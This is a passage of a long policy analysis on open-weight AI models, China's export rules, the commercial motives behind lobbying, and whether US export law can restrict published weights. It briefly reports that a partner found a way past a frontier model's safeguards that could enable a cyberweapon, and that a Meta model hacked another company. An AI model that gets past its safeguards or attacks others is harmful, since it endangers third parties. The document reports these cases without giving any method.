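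The draft rules of 16 October were milder. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. The ministry explained that the controls would not cover anything already public through open-source release or academic papers, and that new open-source releases would get automatic licences, so they could in effect leave China as soon as the exporter filed the paperwork (Xie and Huang (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Online access would not count as an export. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence to export AI that helps find software flaws.

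Until the final rules take effect, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce, requires companies to register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to a state-linked account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). So far, then, Beijing has created a way to supervise releases and has mostly let them continue.

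The Chinese reasons partly resemble the American ones.

| Consideration | American debate | Chinese debate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping abilities from a rival | The main argument against releases | A concern, though the rival already has stronger models |
| Misuse by anyone | Amodei's reason for testing before release | The ministry's main stated reason for controls |
| Influence abroad | The main reason in this reply to keep publishing | A reason to keep publishing, especially for poorer countries |
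| Shortage of chips | Hardly applies | A strong reason to keep publishing |

China gives up less by releasing model weights while its models trail America's. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because few people have the computing power to use them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has it, also has better models of its own. By the same reasoning as for American releases, a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights saves America almost no development time. It would start to save America some time if it took the lead.

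China also benefits from open weights in ways that don't depend on foreign users. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a published model, and the army and the banks can run it offline on secret data. American releases would not take away these benefits. Beijing would therefore have good reasons to let its companies publish even if nobody abroad became dependent on their models, so its support for openness is weaker evidence of a strategy of dependence than the House chairmen suggest. The chairmen do have some direct evidence of such a strategy, from researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This suggests that some people in Beijing want dependence, but it doesn't show that they know how to create it with models anyone can copy.

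Misuse is the most likely reason for Beijing to change course on open models. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using them, since the state watches Chinese networks closely and the most capable models can require hardware costing millions of dollars. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could plausibly persuade officials to change course. The legal scholar Huang Li has proposed barring the publication of any model that could help find system vulnerabilities or make biological or chemical weapons. Taken literally, the proposal would have stopped Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3.

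Chinese companies may also close their models without being told to. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only as a service. If more Chinese companies did the same, American companies could win users with weaker open models than they need today. Jamison (2026) argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that Washington should respond to Chinese restrictions by spreading its own technology. But these closures would also make it harder to tell how much an American release gave away, because the models China published would no longer show how good its best ones were.

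## The charge that the argument protects closed companies

In 2024 Marc Andreessen accused Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, of lobbying to ban open source, in a quarrel about American releases. The accusation returned in July 2026, mostly over proposals to restrict Chinese models. Both times, the charge was that companies that sell closed models were using fear of China to get rid of cheaper competitors.

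The accusation combines three claims:

- Closed developers would profit from limits on open-weight models.
- They make the argument about China because they would profit.
- The argument is therefore false.

Closed developers would almost certainly profit if the argument prevailed, though their motives are much harder to establish. But the argument could be sound even if everyone making it cared only about money. How soon China could match a model depends on Chinese engineers, chips and spies, not on who profits. Likewise, Nvidia profits when people believe that open models help defenders, but Hugging Face did need an open model to investigate the July 2026 break-in.

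An interest does make a speaker's word worth less. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distillation, and a closed developer then says that they do. If it would say so 90% of the time when the claim was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

With these invented numbers, the statement provides almost no evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it either. A company with the opposite interest might say the same thing 50% of the time if the claim was true and only 5% of the time if it was false, so its statement would raise the estimate to about 91%. It therefore makes sense to look for evidence from outside the companies, and to pay attention when a company says something that costs it money.

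### How free weights hold down prices

Nobody can sell access to Claude without Anthropic's consent, so Anthropic can charge much more than the model costs to run. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to that model. These companies have no training costs to recover, and competition between them pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model.

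The open model also limits what a closed developer can charge for a better one. Suppose hosts sell an open model for $2 per million tokens, and a customer thinks a closed model's better answers are worth an extra $3. The closed developer can charge that customer at most $5. If a new open model at the same price halves that extra value, the maximum falls to $3.50. An American open model has the same effect as a Chinese one of equal quality and price, so a closed developer that cared only about profit would want both restricted.

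Kimi K3 shows why this worries them. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that it outranked Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text answers and cost roughly 40% less. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that cheaper, more interchangeable models could reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's profit margins as both prepared to go public. In October 2026, Anthropic took its first public step towards doing so by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

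A Chinese developer can lose much less by publishing its model's weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Other hosts could serve customers Moonshot would have had to turn away.

Few people dispute that a ban on Chinese models would help American closed developers. Amodei acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been his goal. The gain might be smaller than it looks, because customers could switch to American open models and higher AI prices could reduce demand for every company's products.

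Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that the commercial problem is also a public one. According to cloudmagazin (2026), he said that open models help people adopt AI about as well as closed ones do, but slow progress at the frontier because nobody will want to invest billions in training the next model if a free competitor soon matches each new one. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz called this a stupid thing to say.

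Stout (2026) gave a better answer in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, arguing that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for frontier models, and that if customers stop, the frontier models weren't worth their price. Stout's example is Linux, a free operating system on which companies built Android and much of the cloud business. But a customer might value a frontier model highly and still wait three months for a free one that is nearly as good. Governments grant patents to deal with much the same problem.

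Investors don't seem discouraged so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that by October Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, when Kimi K3 came out, but the timing alone doesn't show that Kimi was the cause. Ball's argument also isn't specific to China, since an American open model would discourage investment just as much.

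### Ball's posts and Sacks's accusation

Ball also predicted in his posts that the Trump administration would leave Chinese models legal but impose "large amounts of regulatory risk" on their users. Newcomer quotes him as expecting agencies to issue "soft law that creates FUD", meaning guidance without legal force that spreads fear, uncertainty and doubt. Newcomer wondered whether Ball also wanted this.

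David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they govern instead of the public. Ball then wrote that he wasn't proposing "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" as a good idea. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) calls this a clarification. The clarification withdrew any endorsement of the policy but not the prediction. Ball and OpenAI have said that his posts weren't the company's official position. The posts are evidence that someone senior at OpenAI had thought about how such a policy would work, but they fall well short of showing that the company asked for it.

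Sacks went further that weekend, writing that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He had made a similar accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). He repeated the charge in August 2026, and Fortune (2026) described the alleged strategy as persuading the government to adopt rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

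A ban removes competitors directly, whereas expensive safety rules deter those that can't afford to comply. Evidence that Anthropic wants strict testing therefore doesn't show that it wants a ban on Chinese models.

Sacks himself said in March 2026 that Anthropic might have acted for ideological reasons rather than to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). If so, Anthropic believes its own warnings about the danger, and the question is whether they are correct. Sacks also has interests as an investor in AI companies, and so does Beijing, which wants foreigners to keep using Chinese models. China Daily, a state newspaper, made the same charge in *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026).

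### The open letter

On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share a letter defending open weights (Lichtenberg, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, 2026). The original version of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. None of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

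PPC Land counted 77 names on the letter a few days later, and the copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 by 3 August. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. OpenAI had signed by 25 July (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*), and Google signed the same weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

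Signing the letter required little of OpenAI. The letter asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but it doesn't mention China or commit anyone to publishing weights. It also accepts targeted action against people who unlawfully extract abilities from closed models. OpenAI could therefore sign it and still warn officials about Moonshot.

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may have worried about the government deciding which models companies could offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and had just seen them force Anthropic's best models off the market. On that reading, OpenAI still signed out of self-interest, but not the kind Sacks had in mind.

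### What rests on unnamed sources

The claim that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied against Chinese models comes mostly from people whose names the public doesn't know.

- The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two companies were quietly lobbying on a shared agenda. They wanted lagging rivals such as Meta and SpaceXAI to submit to government reviews too, and they were raising alarms about Chinese open models.
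- The New York Times reported that they had pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors, citing national security. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* explains that the newspaper relied on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials.
- One source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months.

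The exception is Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, who told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". He saw it as mostly about money and market power. His opinion is about the whole dispute and doesn't confirm what anyone asked for.

The reports agree that both companies warned officials about Chinese models, and this is probably true. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes such warnings as a position the two companies share. It is much less certain that either asked for a ban. The administration was divided, so an official who opposed restrictions had a reason to present them as the laboratories' idea. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, though it is suing Microsoft as well, which was on the other side of this dispute.

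OpenAI said publicly that progress in Chinese open models "reinforce[s] the need for a coherent national framework" and is not an argument against openness. Anthropic declined to comment to the New York Times. In his post, Amodei denies only that Anthropic has sought a ban on open-weight models as a category. He openly supports measures to deter distillation, and sanctions on Moonshot for distilling Claude would hurt a competitor without banning the whole category. So his denial and most of the reporting could both be accurate.

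### The companies that want open models

Forlini observed that everyone speaking against a ban had a business interest in preventing one. Nvidia's is probably the largest. It gains from every new model that needs chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less, partly by designing their own. Open models spread computing work across many smaller buyers who, as Tom's Hardware explains, can't switch to an in-house chip as Google or Amazon can. The letter also asks the government to help startups and researchers get more computing power, much of which would presumably come from Nvidia.

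According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and many other signatories want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also sells its own closed models and publishes smaller open ones, so it can make money whether customers choose open or closed models.

Companies that build products on other people's models want those models to be cheap. Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome. DoorDash, which uses many Chinese models, also signed the letter. Two days before the letter came out, nearly 200 startups had written to the administration to oppose a broad ban on Chinese models and ask for targeted safeguards instead. They warned that a ban would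 give the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes one founder as saying that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". That sounds exaggerated, since DoorDash told the House committees that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately. A startup with little money might struggle more with the higher prices, but it could still use American open models.

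Mozilla and Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, are both signatories and sources of evidence on China's progress. Their work deserves to be checked as carefully as Anthropic's.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta is the most instructive case because it has changed its position twice. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued for publishing weights and openly gave a business reason. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him saying that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed company's, because Meta didn't depend on selling access to models. By July 2025 he was warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, and over the following year it mixed open and closed releases.

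On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop. It also said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that the company may have been trying to regain momentum after recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

These changes fit Meta's commercial position fairly well. In 2024 it was challenging companies that sold closed models. In 2025 it was spending heavily to build a leading model, which would have been worth keeping to itself. A year later it was behind. A company that is behind loses little by giving its model away, and doing so may force the leaders to cut their prices.

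A more innocent explanation is that anyone could download Kimi K3 by August 2026, so publishing a similar American model would have given China much less than it would have a year earlier. Zuckerberg also wanted American open models to compete with foreign ones. But in 2025 he had justified caution by citing the dangers of superintelligence, which better Chinese models don't reduce. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that his new case for openness came days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

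Zuckerberg's view of distillation also suits Meta. He wrote that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe". Nobody objects to Meta distilling its own larger model to make Muse Glimmer. But Meta trails OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has more to learn from their models' answers than they have to learn from its models' answers.

### Signs that help judge an interested argument

A company is more likely to believe its own argument if it accepts rules that go against its interests, and if its view stays the same when its market position changes. Agreement from people with nothing to gain is also useful, though it is better evidence that the argument is right than that the company is sincere.

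| Company | Main commercial interest | Does it accept costly rules? | Does its position follow its market position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Selling closed models | Yes, including government power to block its releases | Unclear, since its interest has barely changed |
| OpenAI | Selling closed models | Some, but weaker ones than Anthropic | To some extent |
| Google | Selling closed models and hosting open ones | Yes, a body to test models before release | Perhaps, since it signed the letter late |
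| Microsoft | Selling access to many models | None in the letter | Unclear |
| Nvidia | Selling chips | None in the letter | Unclear, since its interest has barely changed |
| Meta | Users and influence, more than model sales | Its August essay asks for fewer restrictions | Yes, twice |
| Replit and DoorDash | Cheap models | None in the letter | Unclear |

Anthropic's record is strongest on supporting rules that would burden its own business. In June 2026 it proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. When Amodei called for mandatory testing again in July, the government had already forced the company to withdraw its best models once, so he knew how much such powers could harm it. Anthropic also endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed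 a version without that requirement.

Even so, a rule that burdens Anthropic can burden its competitors more. Testers may assume that users will remove a published model's safeguards, so an open model would have to be safe without them, while a closed one could pass with its safeguards on. That might be sensible, but it would favour closed developers. Anthropic would lose little from its other two proposals. Chip controls burden Nvidia and Chinese laboratories, and a crackdown on distillation protects Claude. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's stock-market filing plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, though companies write such documents to attract investors.

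Anthropic probably lost some goodwill by refusing to sign the letter, since Axios reports that its relations with developers, policymakers and partners were already strained. It could have signed, as OpenAI did, and kept lobbying. The refusal is some evidence of its sincerity, but a company that expected to gain from restrictions might also have refused.

OpenAI's position is harder to pin down. OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that there were many paths to safe and beneficial AI. After DeepSeek's success, it published its gpt-oss models, which Fortune (2025) called a strategic response to its Chinese competitors. According to Newsio (2025), Altman said that most of the world would otherwise have built on Chinese open models. A year later OpenAI warned officials about Chinese open models and signed a letter defending openness. These actions can be consistent if OpenAI wants American open models to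 replace Chinese ones. They are also what one would expect of a company that mainly sells closed models and wants to stay on good terms with both sides. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Altman as trying to occupy both sides of the divide.

Google's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test frontier models before release. Its voluntary reviews could later become binding, and they would apply to Google's own models. Nvidia has not asked for any comparable restriction on its own business, so Huang's support for open models is weak evidence, though he may still be right about them.

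Each side often prefers rules for the other, as the fight over government reviews shows. According to The Information, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted reviews to cover more of their rivals' models, while some of those rivals wanted reviews to concentrate on Anthropic and OpenAI. A review based on a model's measured abilities would be fairer than either proposal, and the companies had discussed one with the government.

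People with less at stake don't consistently side with either camp. NTIA found in 2024 that the evidence didn't justify restricting American open weights. Brookings, the R Street Institute and the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* also favour open models, although think tanks often take money from companies, so their donors are worth checking. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about open source but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

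The closed companies also have some independent support. The British and American institutes' tests support the concern that open models can help attackers, and three American security agencies have endorsed the accusation of large-scale distillation. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a safety non-profit, thinks the danger is so great that governments should pause advanced AI development, which would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most. So outsiders support the closed companies' warnings much more than they support limits on open weights that would help those companies.

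### Claims that need outside evidence

Outsiders can measure the lag between American and Chinese models, but they can't check the accusations of distillation without the companies' account records. Anthropic could let CAISI or an independent auditor examine a sample of its logs without publishing customers' data. If either confirmed the 16 million exchanges, Anthropic's stake in the number would no longer matter much.

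The White House could do something similar for Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems, according to Tom's Hardware. Publishing the tests behind that finding would let researchers try to repeat them, though researchers would still need to establish how much the copied answers improved the model.

Anthropic has at least acted as though it believes its accusation. In October 2026 it stopped users from altering the conversation history they send to Claude, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, as Zhou describes. This doesn't show how much Moonshot learned, but such changes take engineering time and can annoy honest customers, so a company that only wanted an argument to use in Washington would have less reason to make them.

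On the other side, an Nvidia executive told Axios that open development "produces stronger defense". Researchers could test this claim too, by recording which models people used to find the flaws that became public in October 2026 and how quickly users of open and closed models fixed them.

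## Whether publishing weights counts as an export to China

Even someone who fully accepts the argument against releasing a particular American model needs a legal way to stop the release. American export law mostly covers things that one person sends to another and excludes most of what people publish to the whole world. Export controls may therefore be harder to use than they seem, even though China can download any model released to the public.

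### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as goods. According to BIS's *Part 734*, an exporter first checks whether the item or activity is subject to the regulations.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes two ways to export weights, if export rules cover them. One is to send or take them out of the country. The other is a "deemed export", which means releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats that as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A closed developer would therefore be exporting its weights if it sent them to Beijing, and probably also if it gave them to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco. The second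 case is less certain because deemed exports don't include object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and weights are about as hard for people to read as object code.

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, US export regulations don't cover unclassified technology or software once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. So when Chinese military researchers downloaded a Llama model that Meta had published, Meta hadn't exported it to them in the legal sense. Meta's ban on military use probably makes no difference, since the test concerns restrictions on sharing the file. A licence that stopped people from sharing copies might keep a model under the regulations.

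The exclusion has two exceptions. The regulations still cover some published encryption software, as well as files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun, even when those files are on the internet. The gun exception, which dates from 2020, is the closer precedent for weights because it covers files that machines use directly, not ones that people read for information. The Commerce Department could presumably write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, but it would have to defend that exception in court.

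### Are weights speech?

The free-speech objection comes from a 1990s legal dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both under the export rules of the time. Bernstein sued and won, and a federal appeals court agreed that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

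The slogan "code is speech" comes in large part from this case, but the ruling has no legal force. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. Two other appeals courts later held that source code can be protected speech, but one of them still upheld an order against distributing a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs.

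Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks weights are not generally speech. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but even a skilled engineer can't understand a model by reading the billions of numbers in its weights. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that giving someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech.

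This seems right for most downloads, since someone who gets Kimi K3 from Hugging Face usually wants to run it. It is less convincing for researchers who analyse weights to learn how models work. Rozenshtein also accepts that a restriction might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game. But he notes that most people use models through an online service and never need the weights.

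The digital rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, wrote in June 2026 that restricting AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did. It also warned that officials can easily abuse export controls. The warning is the stronger argument, because EFF doesn't explain why unreadable weights should get the protection that courts gave to readable code.

No court seems to have settled whether publishing weights counts as an export to China. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. These protections would presumably be clear standards, a deadline for decisions and a right to go to court.

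Research papers are much easier to classify than weights, because the First Amendment plainly protects them. DeepSeek built on published American research, which the government has the least power to restrict.

### Official decisions in 2024 and 2025

These decisions mostly concern American releases, although Senator Josh Hawley's bill covered Chinese models too.

| Step | Published American weights | What it accepted of the argument |
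|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, July 2024 | No restriction for now | The ability could matter to state power, but the evidence didn't show that restriction was worth its costs |
| ENFORCE Act, 2024, not passed | Commerce could have restricted them | All five premises might hold for some models |
| Biden administration's rule, January 2025 | Exempt | For closed weights, the whole case for withholding; for published ones, not that delay was worth the cost |
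| Withdrawal of that rule, May 2025 | Still exempt | It disputed the cost of controls, not the danger of the models |
| Hawley's bill, 2025, not passed | No exports to China | All five premises, for every model |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Encouraged | AI matters to state power, but publishing is worth more than delay |

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or simply promoting openness. In 2024 it chose monitoring, but its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* preserved the option of restricting certain classes of weights later. NTIA did not reject Khosla's argument about some future model.

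The ENFORCE Act, which Michael McCaul backed, would have made that option easier to use by giving Commerce clearer power to require licences for AI systems that threatened national security. It wouldn't itself have banned any release. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reports that important figures in the Biden administration privately thought the security risks of AI outweighed the drawbacks of controlling it. They hadn't worked out how to restrict software that anyone could copy.

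Hawley's bill would have gone much further, banning Americans from exporting any model to China or importing any from there, including open ones, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. To comply, a developer would have had to check who was downloading its model. Just Security argues that this would destroy open access without reliably keeping the files from China, because intermediaries could pass them on. It prefers assessing each model's risks and giving only vetted researchers access to the most dangerous ones.

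The Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open models and treated their spread abroad as a strategic advantage. In an August 2025 post, Michael Kratsios recalled that policymakers in Washington had been debating a ban on open-weight models a year earlier. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) took the post to mean that the administration opposed export controls on such models.

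### Guarding closed weights and freeing published ones

The January 2025 rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first to put model weights on the export control list. BIS applied the control to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted every open-weight model. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.

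It seems absurd at first that a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but could have published them for everyone, including that customer, without one.

BIS reasoned that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Its exemption for weaker closed models follows a similar logic, because nobody needs to divert a closed model if they can download a better one. Just Security adds a political reason. SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated open models along with closed ones, had recently met an intense backlash, and the governor had vetoed it.

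The paradox also did little harm as long as companies didn't want to publish their best models. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training is unlikely to give the model away to avoid some paperwork. In effect, the rule relied on commercial interest to keep frontier weights closed and on licences to control where companies sent them. If a company published frontier weights, as Meta had come close to doing in 2024, the release that gave China the most would be free of controls.

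Another problem with the exemption for weaker closed models is that it would have expanded as open models from any country improved. If BIS had judged power by general test scores, every American closed model that scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been exempt by December 2026. Exempting them makes sense for general ability, but one of them might still be the best in the world at hacking.

The rule would have required BIS to check regularly whether the benefits of openness still outweighed the risks, but BIS began to withdraw it on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* reported that the bureau promised a replacement without saying when it would come or what it would contain. The withdrawal also dropped the special control on closed weights, which removed the paradox. Commerce could still require a licence by writing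 to a particular company.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic such a letter. It required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the company switched both models off for everyone within hours because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

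The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said a trusted partner of both had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The legal basis was doubtful because no weights left Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. BIS had also said in 2016 that the mere ability to access technology doesn't count as a release of it. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China,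 but it applied to all foreigners.

Commerce could argue that distillation makes access to a model almost as good as a copy. Harvard Law Review replies that people can also reverse-engineer object code, and that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export. It also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weak, since Anthropic's customers received answers rather than a model they could pass on. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), so the legal questions remained unresolved.

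If an American company had published the weights of an equally capable model on 11 June, the regulations would no longer have covered the file by the next day, so a letter to the company could not have restricted its export. The company also could not have switched the model off. Chinese laboratories could have kept their copies, removed the safeguards and trained the model further.

Commerce would have had to act before the weights were published. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, so in that respect its case would have been stronger than in June. But an order not to publish would also raise the strongest form of the free-speech objection, and a secret letter with no published standard would be a poor way to test it.

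So the government acted against a model whose developer could still monitor its users and repair its safeguards, though it would have had almost no power over an equally capable model that people could already download. This may still be rational, because restricting one model can delay attackers even if another can't be restricted. But the government's inability to restrict the downloadable model is a poor reason to treat it as safer.

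Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that Chinese labs released Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2 around the time of the order. It calls them comparable to Anthropic's models. This overstates their ability, because GLM-5.2 was well behind even the older Mythos Preview at hacking. Still, GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August, and Commerce couldn't have had it switched off by writing to its users. Transformer grants that an export control can gain time, but doesn't think time alone makes anyone safe.

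The letter is also hard to reconcile with the administration's support for open models. If it was too dangerous for a British customer to use Fable 5 through a monitored service, publishing a similar model should have been unacceptable. The Action Plan encourages open models without setting a limit on their ability, though an official could say that the encouragement covers only models below some level.

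The government's later testing arrangements may not fill that gap. In August, Park reported in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that the voluntary framework left out open-weight models. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. If Park is right, the framework excludes models whose release nobody can reverse. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from rules on reducing risk. That position is sensible for both American and Chinese models.

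### Measures against Chinese open models

Restricting Chinese models is a different legal problem, because Americans are receiving the files instead of sending them. In 2025 officials considered an Entity List designation, a security warning, limits on hosting and rules to protect American supply chains. According to Axios, colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of them.

The ideas came back after Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. By then Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and important opponent of regulation, had left, and officials were more worried about hacking. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Industry lobbied hard against broad restrictions, and Americans still had few open models as cheap and capable as the Chinese ones.

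| Measure | Whom it would bind | What it could do about copies already in America | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Americans sending technology to the developer | Very little | Zhipu listed in January 2025 over military links; by mid-October 2026, nobody listed over distillation |
| Sanctions | Americans dealing with the developer | Stop payments and paid licences, perhaps not free use | Threatened |
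| Security warning | Nobody | Put off cautious companies | General warning dropped in 2025; agencies accused six companies of distillation in September 2026 |
| Supply-chain rules | American users and suppliers | Potentially ban their use | Draft dropped in 2025 |
| Hosting limits | Cloud companies and other hosts | Remove them from many American data centres | Order dropped in 2025; liability for hosts discussed again in 2026 |
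| Procurement rules | Federal agencies and contractors | End their use in government work | House committees recommended a ban |

The Entity List is a weak way to stop people from running a laboratory's current model. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading a file sends it almost nothing. Zhipu had been on the list for a year and a half when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July break-in. A source close to the administration told Axios that listing the laboratories would effectively cut off American access, but Zhipu's case suggests otherwise. A listing can still make it harder for a laboratory to get American technology for its next model, and it may worry some users' lawyers.

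Sanctions could have more effect, especially on companies that pay Chinese developers for support or a commercial licence. But the main law behind such sanctions protects "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review treats it as at least arguable that an AI model qualifies. If weights count, sanctions could stop an American company from paying Moonshot but not from using Kimi. Stout notes that Bessent has said "open source is not open season on American IP". Proof that Moonshot had distilled Claude might justify punishing Moonshot, but it wouldn't by itself show that running Kimi on an American server was dangerous.

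Supply-chain powers are a better legal fit. An executive order lets officials act against foreign communications technology that threatens American security. According to Harvard Law Review, the order is unsuitable for controlling access to Claude because it was meant for imports. For the same reason, it might suit a Chinese model. Officials could use it to bar American companies from using certain models, even if the companies already had the files, though such a rule would probably face a challenge over users' speech rights.

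Limits on hosting would affect the largest models most, because few companies can run those without a data centre. The order that officials considered in 2025 would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. No host can honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden flaw, so cautious cloud companies might have dropped the models. The order would have had little effect on people running small Qwen models on their laptops.

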